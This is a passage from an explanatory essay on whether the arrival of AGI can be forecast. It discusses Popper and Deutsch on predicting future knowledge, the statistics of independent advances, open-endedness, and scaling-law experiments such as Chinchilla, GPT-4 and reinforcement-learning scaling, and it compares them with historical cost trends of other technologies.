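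In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch denies that a good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge will significantly affect that outcome. He accepts probabilities that come from an explanation, such as the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit Earth in the next thousand years. But if he is right about new knowledge, neither Kokotajlo's 50% nor Erdil's 20% for the same event has any basis.

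Deutsch has had trouble keeping to this rule. Walker reminded him that in his own book he expects people to stop dying of old age within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that it would be prophecy to say that people will solve a problem within a certain number of years, and that he was wrong if he had phrased it that way. He could defend it only as a personal conjecture, supported by the point that no known law of nature makes ageing unavoidable. By this standard, it is respectable to claim that no known law rules out AGI, but not that AGI will arrive by 2030. Yet in the same interview he praised a 1970s book for arguing that the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, because it explained why the Soviet system could not last. He said it was "only five years out". So Deutsch seems willing to credit an approximate date for a unique event if there is an explanation behind it. An AGI forecaster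 who extrapolates a trend would then also need to explain why the trend exists and why it should continue.

### Predicting a date without predicting the idea

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then we have none of it. The definition doesn't establish how much of it there will be or rule out correct predictions about it. The article also mentions a milder reply, that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build one.

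AGI is more like television than like MacIntyre's wheel, because the usual definitions describe what an AGI could do and leave open how it would work. People can therefore talk about it before anyone has invented it. The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted "a much easier way to move heavy loads" without inventing the wheel.

Predicting when an invention will arrive is harder than naming it, but it is not a contradiction either. A thief who tries every combination on a four-digit lock, at one per second, will open it within 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes. The thief can work this out without knowing the combination. Popper's argument rules out predicting the combination, since anyone who could do so could open the lock at once, but it does not rule out predicting the maximum time needed. However, the thief has to know how many combinations there are, and nobody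 knows how many ideas researchers will have to try before they reach AGI.

People who expect surprises are also making a forecast. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that Popper's argument depends on a weak form of historicism. This conclusion has some merit, because to apply the argument to the future, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and influencing history, and the main evidence for this is that it has done so until now. Predicting that discoveries will stop is no safer. Zender quotes the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that science had already found the more important fundamental laws of physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. A forecaster who expects AI to plateau because the big ideas are used up takes the same kind of risk.

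### When surprises average out

How well surprises average out depends on how many there are. Suppose that a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent gains, and that their sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. The standard deviation of such a gain, the usual measure of spread, equals its average size, μ. The average total for a year is *n*μ, and the standard deviation of the total is √*n* × μ. Dividing the second by the first gives

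relative spread = 1/√*n*

With 100 gains a year, the spread is 10%, and progress falls between 84% and 117% of the average in nine years out of ten. The spread rises to 71% with two gains a year, and the range that covers nine years out of ten widens to between 18% and 237%. The spread is smaller over longer periods because they contain more gains. A field with two gains a year has 20 in a decade, which reduces the spread to 22%. A forecaster might therefore predict the decade's progress fairly well without being able to describe any of the coming discoveries.

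This reply to Popper and MacIntyre depends on assumptions that may be false for AI. One is that the gains are independent. If they all rely on the same chips and budgets, a bad year for one will tend to be a bad year for the others. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of gains, the spread for 100 gains is 33% instead of 10%, and adding more gains cannot reduce it below about 32%.

Predictability also depends on the sizes of the gains. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, most gains are small but a few are enormous. Suppose the chance that a gain exceeds *x* units is 1/*x*^1.5, for any *x* above 1. The average gain is then 3 units, so 100 gains a year produce about 300 units on average. But about once in 80 years, a single gain exceeds 400 units, which is more than the field's total in an average year. Ten years of records would probably contain no gain that large, so a forecaster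 would have little warning of one. If the gains followed an exponential distribution with the same average, a gain that large would practically never occur. The 1/√*n* formula does not apply to the heavy-tailed case, because the variance is infinite.

Averaging also fails if one missing idea blocks everything else. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. They might find it in the first year, but there is a 12% chance they will still be looking after twenty. Gains elsewhere would not bring the idea closer, though they might make overall progress look steady on a graph.

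The timing of AGI then depends heavily on whether one idea can replace another. In a hypothetical case, ten promising ideas each have an independent 10% chance a year of working out. If any one of them is enough for AGI, the chance of success is 65% within one year and 88% within two. If AGI requires all ten, the chance takes 26 years to pass 50%. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would be reasonable in the first case but far too early in the second.

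### Open-endedness as a forecaster's error

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, give "open-ended" a formal definition. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of items, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

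- Novelty: if the observer stops learning at *t*, then for every future item *T* there is a still later item *T*′ that is harder to predict, so that ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes any given future item easier to predict, so that ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Their everyday example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. To a student who knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones. A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because once the observer learns that it is static, nothing new appears. One that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because past channels don't help predict the next.

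Suppose the observer is an AI forecaster and AI progress is open-ended in this sense. If she makes forecasts in 2026, then for any year she forecasts, there is a later year she would forecast less well. But her forecast for 2035 will improve if she makes it again in 2030. This supports Genewein and colleagues' advice to revise forecasts often.

However, her errors can stay small. The novelty condition requires them to keep growing, but not by any particular amount. Errors of 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and so on, always rising but never reaching 2%, would satisfy it. So a field could be open-ended by this definition even if forecasters were always nearly right about it.

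Open-endedness also depends on what the observer is trying to predict. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose how to measure error, which determines which features of the items count. The student who tries to predict what the laboratory's papers will contain may find them endlessly surprising, while an administrator who only predicts how many it will publish each year may not. Similarly, AI could be open-ended for someone trying to predict the next training method but quite predictable for someone forecasting next year's score on an index.

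A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an AI agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible variants. AdA kept surprising observers with new skills for about a month of training. The novelty then began to level off because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's network was too small. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat AdA as open-ended with a time horizon of about one month. Someone who saw only the first two weeks might have expected the surprises to continue.

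In 2024 they also predicted that models trained on passively collected data would soon stop improving much through scale alone, and would not reach superhuman intelligence that way. They recommended adding methods by which a system generates its own experience, including reinforcement learning. Developers have since put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, so nobody has cleanly tested what scaling on passive data alone would have achieved.

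### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers whose ideas influenced this definition, go further than Popper. In *Questioning Objectives*, which opens their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that aiming at an ambitious goal can be a bad way of reaching it. *Review Essay* explains the problem with a robot in a maze that always moves in whichever direction brings it closer to the exit. The robot can get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit, because every route out of the dead end begins by leading away from the exit. A robot that looks for places it has not yet been will eventually leave the dead end.

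Technology also develops through detours. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* imagines someone a thousand years ago who thought of computation and set out to build a computer. That person would hardly have started with vacuum tubes, yet vacuum tubes were an important step towards the first computers. Modern AI also benefited from video games, for which companies developed the kind of graphics chip later used to train AlexNet. POET, a program described by Hughes and colleagues, provides some experimental support. It evolves simulated terrain together with agents that learn to cross it, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Agents trained this indirect way eventually crossed terrain that direct training could not prepare them for.

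This is a problem for forecasters because a benchmark works rather like the robot's measure of distance, which improves as the robot goes deeper into the dead end. If Sutskever is right that today's models lack something important, rising benchmark scores could be misleading in the same way.

But people do sometimes reach ambitious goals by aiming at them. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in 1969. Stanley and Lehman can reply that their argument in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, as Matuschak notes, applies to goals more than one stepping stone away, and that by 1961 engineers already had rockets that could reach orbit. Amodei could likewise argue that AGI is only one step beyond current methods. If so, companies are right to aim straight for it and their benchmarks may be good guides. Stanley and Lehman provide no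 way to tell in advance how many stepping stones remain. They are also advising people on how to search, not predicting when a whole field will succeed. Thousands of researchers with different interests will produce many stepping stones that no planner would have chosen, and may produce them at a fairly steady rate.

### What argument alone can settle

Philosophical argument can rule out a few claims. One is that someone could fully describe the breakthrough that will produce AGI in 2029 before anyone has made it, since a full description would include the breakthrough itself. Another is that a long trend logically guarantees its own continuation. Argument can also show that some positions that sound contradictory are consistent, such as Altman's view that the trend is certain but the order of advances is unpredictable.

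Choosing between these positions requires facts about AI. The most useful would be how many separate discoveries contribute to a year's progress, how much they vary in size, and whether one can substitute for another. It also matters how much AI will change the process by doing AI research. Other technologies offer a partial guide, since some have improved at steady rates for decades, but the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which developers try to predict a model's performance before they train it.

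## Scaling experiments: what can be predicted before a model is trained

Developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so they first train many small models and extrapolate from the results to decide how big to make a large one and how much data to give it. These experiments are the most direct test of claim 2, that developers can predict a model's training error from its inputs. They also partly test claim 3, that scores on a measure of ability follow a steady trend.

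### Fitting a scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. The team recorded each model's final prediction error, which researchers call *loss*, and fitted the formula

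error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data, since nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The second term is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third comes from its limited data. Fitting the formula means choosing the five constants (*E*, *A*, α, *B* and β) that bring it closest to the measured errors. Developers can then put in the size and data of a model they have not yet trained.

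The team's constants give this prediction for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

error = 1.693 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92

This error is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an error of 1.92 is a perplexity of about 6.8, equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely options for each token.

Hoffmann and colleagues built this model and called it Chinchilla. They had predicted that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for its compute and should have been trained on about four times more data. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, the broad academic exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

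The formula's constants turned out to be wrong, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team had also reported uncertainty ranges so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. One of its lead members confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

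| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A*, α | 406.4, 0.3392 | 482.01, 0.3478 |
| *B*, β | 410.7, 0.2849 | 2085.43, 0.3658 |
| Predicted error for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted error with 10 times the parameters and data | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by less than 3%, but one implies using more than three times as much data as the other. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter because its developers had relied on two other methods that did not have the fault. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio barely changes as compute grows because α and β are nearly equal, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

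An earlier scaling law had caused a more expensive mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Between the two studies, developers built a series of models that were too large for their data. The 2020 study had produced smooth curves, but it had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

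Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute. The corrected formula predicts that this would lower Chinchilla's perplexity from 7.2 to 6.6, and that it would not fall below about 6.2 however far the model was scaled up. Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The formula can't be used to test his view, because it doesn't predict what a model with a perplexity of 6.6 would be able to do.

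### How far the curve reaches

The best-known test of a scaling law came in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how the company had predicted GPT-4's final error. OpenAI used a simpler formula,

error = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is compute and *b* is negative, and fitted it to models trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. The measure was GPT-4's error on the company's own computer code, which the training data did not include, and the prediction was very accurate. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, or between six and seven years of growth in the largest training runs at the usual rate.

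Others have found extrapolation harder. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then tested it on runs with up to 50 times more. The formula describes the whole dataset well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions for these larger runs were less accurate, and they worsened as the gap in compute widened. Li and Maddison's own formula treats training as a noisy descent into a bowl-shaped valley and accounts for how many examples a model sees between updates. In their experiments, it predicted errors at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, though their largest models had only 2 billion parameters.

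Small experiments also need care. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a reliable law. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Good settings are easier to find for larger models. The share of random settings that came close to the best possible result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

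Even well-tuned experiments don't support predictions far beyond the sizes tested. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to several independent samples of runs. The resulting curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because each sample implied a different value of *E*, the error that remains at unlimited scale. The same problem arose when they compared two ways of arranging a transformer's layers. If each design has its own *E*, the one that did worse in the experiments eventually overtakes the other at sizes nobody tested, but if both share the same *E*, it never does. They couldn't tell from the measurements which assumption was right.

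Claim 2 therefore holds up well, within limits. A company that keeps its method fixed and tunes its small models carefully can predict the error of its next model, and perhaps of the one after that, but the limit of the curve is much less certain.

### From error to ability

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell as a power law in compute, and it extrapolated this trend from models with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

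OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, which makes them much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the method works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no measurable pass rate to extrapolate from. The abilities that matter most for AGI may be those that no current model shows.

In the same report, OpenAI described a case where extrapolation failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted an even worse result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did well.

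Forecasters outside OpenAI had less information. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* reviews a forecast that used an estimate of GPT-4's error to predict that the model would score 79.4% on MMLU. GPT-4 broke the record of 75.2%, as predicted, but it scored 86.4%, with about a third fewer wrong answers than the forecast implied.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A year before GPT-4, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models could not do a task and larger ones could. It called these abilities *emergent* and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero until a model had 13 billion parameters, then jumped. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion, so the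 threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

One of their cases, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bears on whether AGI needs new ideas. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, called Word in Context, when given one example. Its developers suspected its architecture or training method and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times its training compute. More scale was enough, where GPT-3's developers had suspected that a new approach was needed. Sutskever and LeCun could be making the same mistake about AGI, though one small test is weak evidence that they are.

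Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains, a score that behaves like *x*ⁿ can make steady progress in *x* look sudden, especially when there are only a few models to compare. The effect gets stronger as a job that one mistake can ruin gets longer. If an answer takes 30 steps and mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the 30th power:

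| Accuracy per step | Answer fully right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per step rises by nine points, while the share of correct answers rises by seventy. Someone who measured accuracy per step could have predicted the jump in correct answers. So Claim 3 can be true for one score and false for another, even when both scores come from the same models doing the same task.

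Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the reply. On six tasks, they found that the models' prediction error fell steadily even while scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no intermediate steps to earn partial credit. They also noted that the steady fall in error had not enabled them to predict when scores would rise.

Later critics argued that a score can improve smoothly because it measures the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, criticises the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). On a test with four options per question, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option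 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining error fell below a certain level, and that smoother scores did not remove this threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists other tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) and translation from French to English.

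*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Whether a model picks the right option also depends on the probability it gives to the wrong ones. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right option might rise from 30% to 40%, while the probability it gives to one wrong option rises from 25% to 45%. The larger model would then answer incorrectly where the smaller one answered correctly, even though it gives the right option a higher probability.

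The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues therefore explains many sudden jumps, but probably not all of them. Many real jobs also resemble the 30-step answer, since a program with one fatal bug doesn't run and a proof with one false step is invalid. In those jobs, users will experience the jumps as sudden even if accuracy per step improves steadily.

### How often real tasks follow a simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common smooth improvement is. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and tested whether each score followed a simple formula based on the model's pretraining error:

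score = *a* × e^(*c* × error) + *b*

Scores rose predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the experiment could also alter the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clear scaling law in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured the models' error on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

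The 39% probably understates how predictable the largest models are. The evidence comes from fairly small models, some of which covered too narrow a range of errors to reveal a trend. That seems to be why one test of yes-or-no questions showed a trend in the first group's data but not in the second's. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurement methods may solve some of these problems. Still, a forecaster who picked a single task and assumed it would follow a simple law would have been wrong more often than right. Averaging over many tasks is safer because some of the irregularities cancel out.

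Ethan Caballero and colleagues showed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) that many scaling curves are better described by several power laws joined together than by a single one. Suppose a model's error rate on some task halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 40% to 20% to 10%, and then starts falling by a factor of four. A forecaster would expect 5% next, but the model would reach 2.5%. Lourie and colleagues explain that measurements from before such a break can't be used to extrapolate beyond it. More of those measurements would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong curve. Genewein and colleagues cite *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* as a reason to trust scaling laws only over a limited range.

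### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, but developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) looking for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the share of mathematics problems a model solved, *R*, on problems held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

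*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score at the start, *C* is the compute used so far and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. (*A* and *B* have different meanings in the Chinchilla formula.) In the team's best method, *B* was about 2. A model trained that way makes 20% of its total gain by half of *C*ₘ, 80% by twice *C*ₘ and 94% by four times *C*ₘ.

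Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. With a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted its course up to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested that they could estimate the ceiling to within about two percentage points. These predictions extended the fitted curves by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI extended its pretraining curve by a factor of up to 10,000.

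Prediction is also harder for tasks further from the training material. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics, but much less so for coding and planning.

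They compared an S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has none. Over the first 200 steps the two were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off. The results show that data can fit a curve almost perfectly and still be equally consistent with a plateau and with continued growth.

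Predictions can reach further in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents that learn to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Its scaling laws accurately predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. They worked much better with Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, than with average points per game. As with emergent abilities, the predictability of progress depended partly on the choice of score.

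Cheng and colleagues also provide some evidence on claim 4, that test scores track general ability. They gave the same mathematics training to two models, Qwen and Gemma. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Better scores in the subject a model is trained on are therefore a poor guide to its other abilities, as Sutskever suspected when he compared today's models to an over-practised student. However, these were single training runs on fairly small models, and leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks.

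### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve results after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. Extra attempts are most useful where software can pick out the correct answer, as it can with formal proofs.

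However, an average score is not enough to predict the benefit. Cheng and colleagues tested the Qwen model on a planning task called BoxNet. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved only 34% of the problems, whereas it would have solved practically all of them if they had been equally hard. The model therefore had almost no chance on about two-thirds of the problems. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the success rate on BoxNet to 9.9% for single attempts and 51% for 1,024 attempts. On mathematics problems, it usually raised the success rate for single attempts but lowered it for 1,024, because the model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve and had lost some of its rarer successes.

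Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only changes how often it uses the ones it already has. Cheng and colleagues sorted a model's answers by strategy before and after such training. The average number of strategies it used per problem fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies may not be new, because 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one. The researchers also proved that a model could solve more problems just by changing how often it uses its existing strategies. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a model trained this way can go beyond what it learned in pretraining.

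Khatri and colleagues let a model reason at greater length during training by raising the limit on its answers from 14,000 tokens to 32,000. Its performance improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of the longer-answer run correctly predicted the second half. A forecast based only on the shorter-answer run would have put that ceiling too low.

### A law for one recipe

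Each of these laws applies to one combination of architecture, data and training method. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error because it trained the smaller models in the same way. When developers change the combination, they have to fit the constants again. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) does this for models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it one token at a time. The same formula fits, but with the new constants the optimal amount of training data is 2.2 to 6.7 times more than with Chinchilla's. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their pretraining error is equal, but according to Lourie and colleagues this no longer holds when the data change.

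Even a small change to the training recipe can raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that the software that generated a model's answers and the software that trained it rounded numbers slightly differently. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% of problems to 61%. More data from the old runs would not have revealed that this was possible, so the *A* in their formula is a limit on one way of training. The same fix made little difference to this model when combined with the team's other improvements, which shows that the effect of one change can depend on the rest of the recipe.

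Scaling laws are more useful once someone has invented a new training method. Developers can fit curves to small runs of the old and new methods to estimate which is likely to do better at full size. The curves help because raw results from small runs can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that led at low compute fell behind with more. These comparisons may also give some early warning that an idea is promising, though mostly to the companies that run them.

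A scaling law cannot predict when researchers will find a better training recipe. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady yearly rate, but that trend spans many recipes, and nobody can derive it from the scaling curve for one. Scaling laws also include no threshold for AGI, so they do not test claim 5, about when AGI will arrive.

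## The historical record of technologies and AI methods

AI has advanced through many training methods, and anyone who extrapolates to AGI assumes that progress will stay steady as the methods change. Other technologies have also changed methods many times, and some have cost records covering decades. Comparable records for AI methods start around 2012.

### How well past costs predict later ones

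In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested how well a simple trend would have predicted the costs of technologies. They collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each one, they fitted a trend to a few years of past costs, used it to forecast the years that followed, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

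Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and the shock is random, with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% dearer than expected this year, the model does not expect the price to drop back to the old line. It expects the usual decline to resume from the new, higher price. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last *m* yearly changes,

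variance of the error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The formula is easy to check. Over τ years there are τ independent shocks, each with variance *K*², which add up to *K*²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ by averaging *m* noisy changes, so the estimate has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives the second term. (A forecaster who has to estimate *K* from the same data should also multiply by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.5 with seven changes and close to 1 with thirty.)

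With seven years of data, the bracket equals 3 + 9/7 ≈ 4.3 for a forecast three years ahead and 7 + 49/7 = 14 for one seven years ahead. The longer forecast has 3.3 times the variance, so its typical error, the square root of the variance, is 1.8 times as large. The real errors in Farmer and Lafond's data had roughly twice the variance this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the data well, and the ratio of typical errors in the example rises to 1.9.

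Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. For one whose cost falls by about 40% a year, the data suggest a *K* of about 0.4. A forecaster with seven years of records would then typically miss the cost three years ahead by a factor of 2.8 and the cost seven years ahead by a factor of 7. At that rate of decline, these errors equal about two and four years of progress. So even if everyone agreed on the score that counts as AGI, and scores followed a curve of this kind, a seven-year forecast would easily be wrong by four years.

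The formula also partly supports Kokotajlo's rule of extending a trend as far forward as it reaches back. When τ equals *m*, the two terms in the bracket are equal. Before that point, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks, and after it, most comes from not knowing the trend's true rate. But the error grows gradually past that point. A forecast twice as far ahead as the rule allows has a typical error only 1.7 times that of one at the limit, and Farmer and Lafond forecast up to 20 years ahead from six years of costs, with errors that grew no faster than the model implied. Very short records are a more serious problem. The correction for estimating *K* needs more than three yearly changes, so nobody can yet apply it to yearly data on a trend that began in 2024.

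A dependable trend can still leave a wide range of outcomes. The price of solar panels fell about 10% a year over the 33 years to 2013, when it reached $0.82 per watt. Extending that trend to 2030 gives a median of about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to a little over $1. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

It is also hard to tell from such records whether technologies improve because time passes or because people make more of them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that assume cost falls at a constant yearly rate (a generalised Moore's law) with forecasts from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two made errors in the same direction and of similar size, as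 one would expect if production had also been growing exponentially. The forecasts would differ only when production slowed, and AI has not yet had a long period of flat spending.

### The technologies missing from the record

People rarely keep decades of figures on a technology that nobody bought, so any collection of long records overrepresents successes. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly by whether data were available, then removed 13 that had not clearly improved. One was nuclear power, whose electricity became two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave it out, and for decades experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. Coal would also have been a poor candidate for a trend, since its price has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years.

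The surviving sample is lopsided in other ways. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical records stop in 1972 because they come from a book published that year, just before the first oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials. Only five technologies (transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved at a speed comparable to AI's. Farmer and Lafond found that removing some of the data made little difference to their results, but this check provides little evidence about technologies that were never in the sample.

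AI has already improved for more than a decade, so the missing failures relevant to it are technologies that improved quickly for ten or fifteen years and then stalled, rather than inventions that never took off. A long enough stall could have kept such technologies out of the final 53. Even the successes show a faint sign of slowing. At horizons beyond 11 years, their costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

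### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) has the opposite bias, because it looked for sudden advances. The research group collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused one, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and found data for 38 related trends. It measured each jump by how many years earlier it came than it would have at the old rate of progress. Suppose a machine's output was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new design now reaches 800. At the old rate, the increase would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

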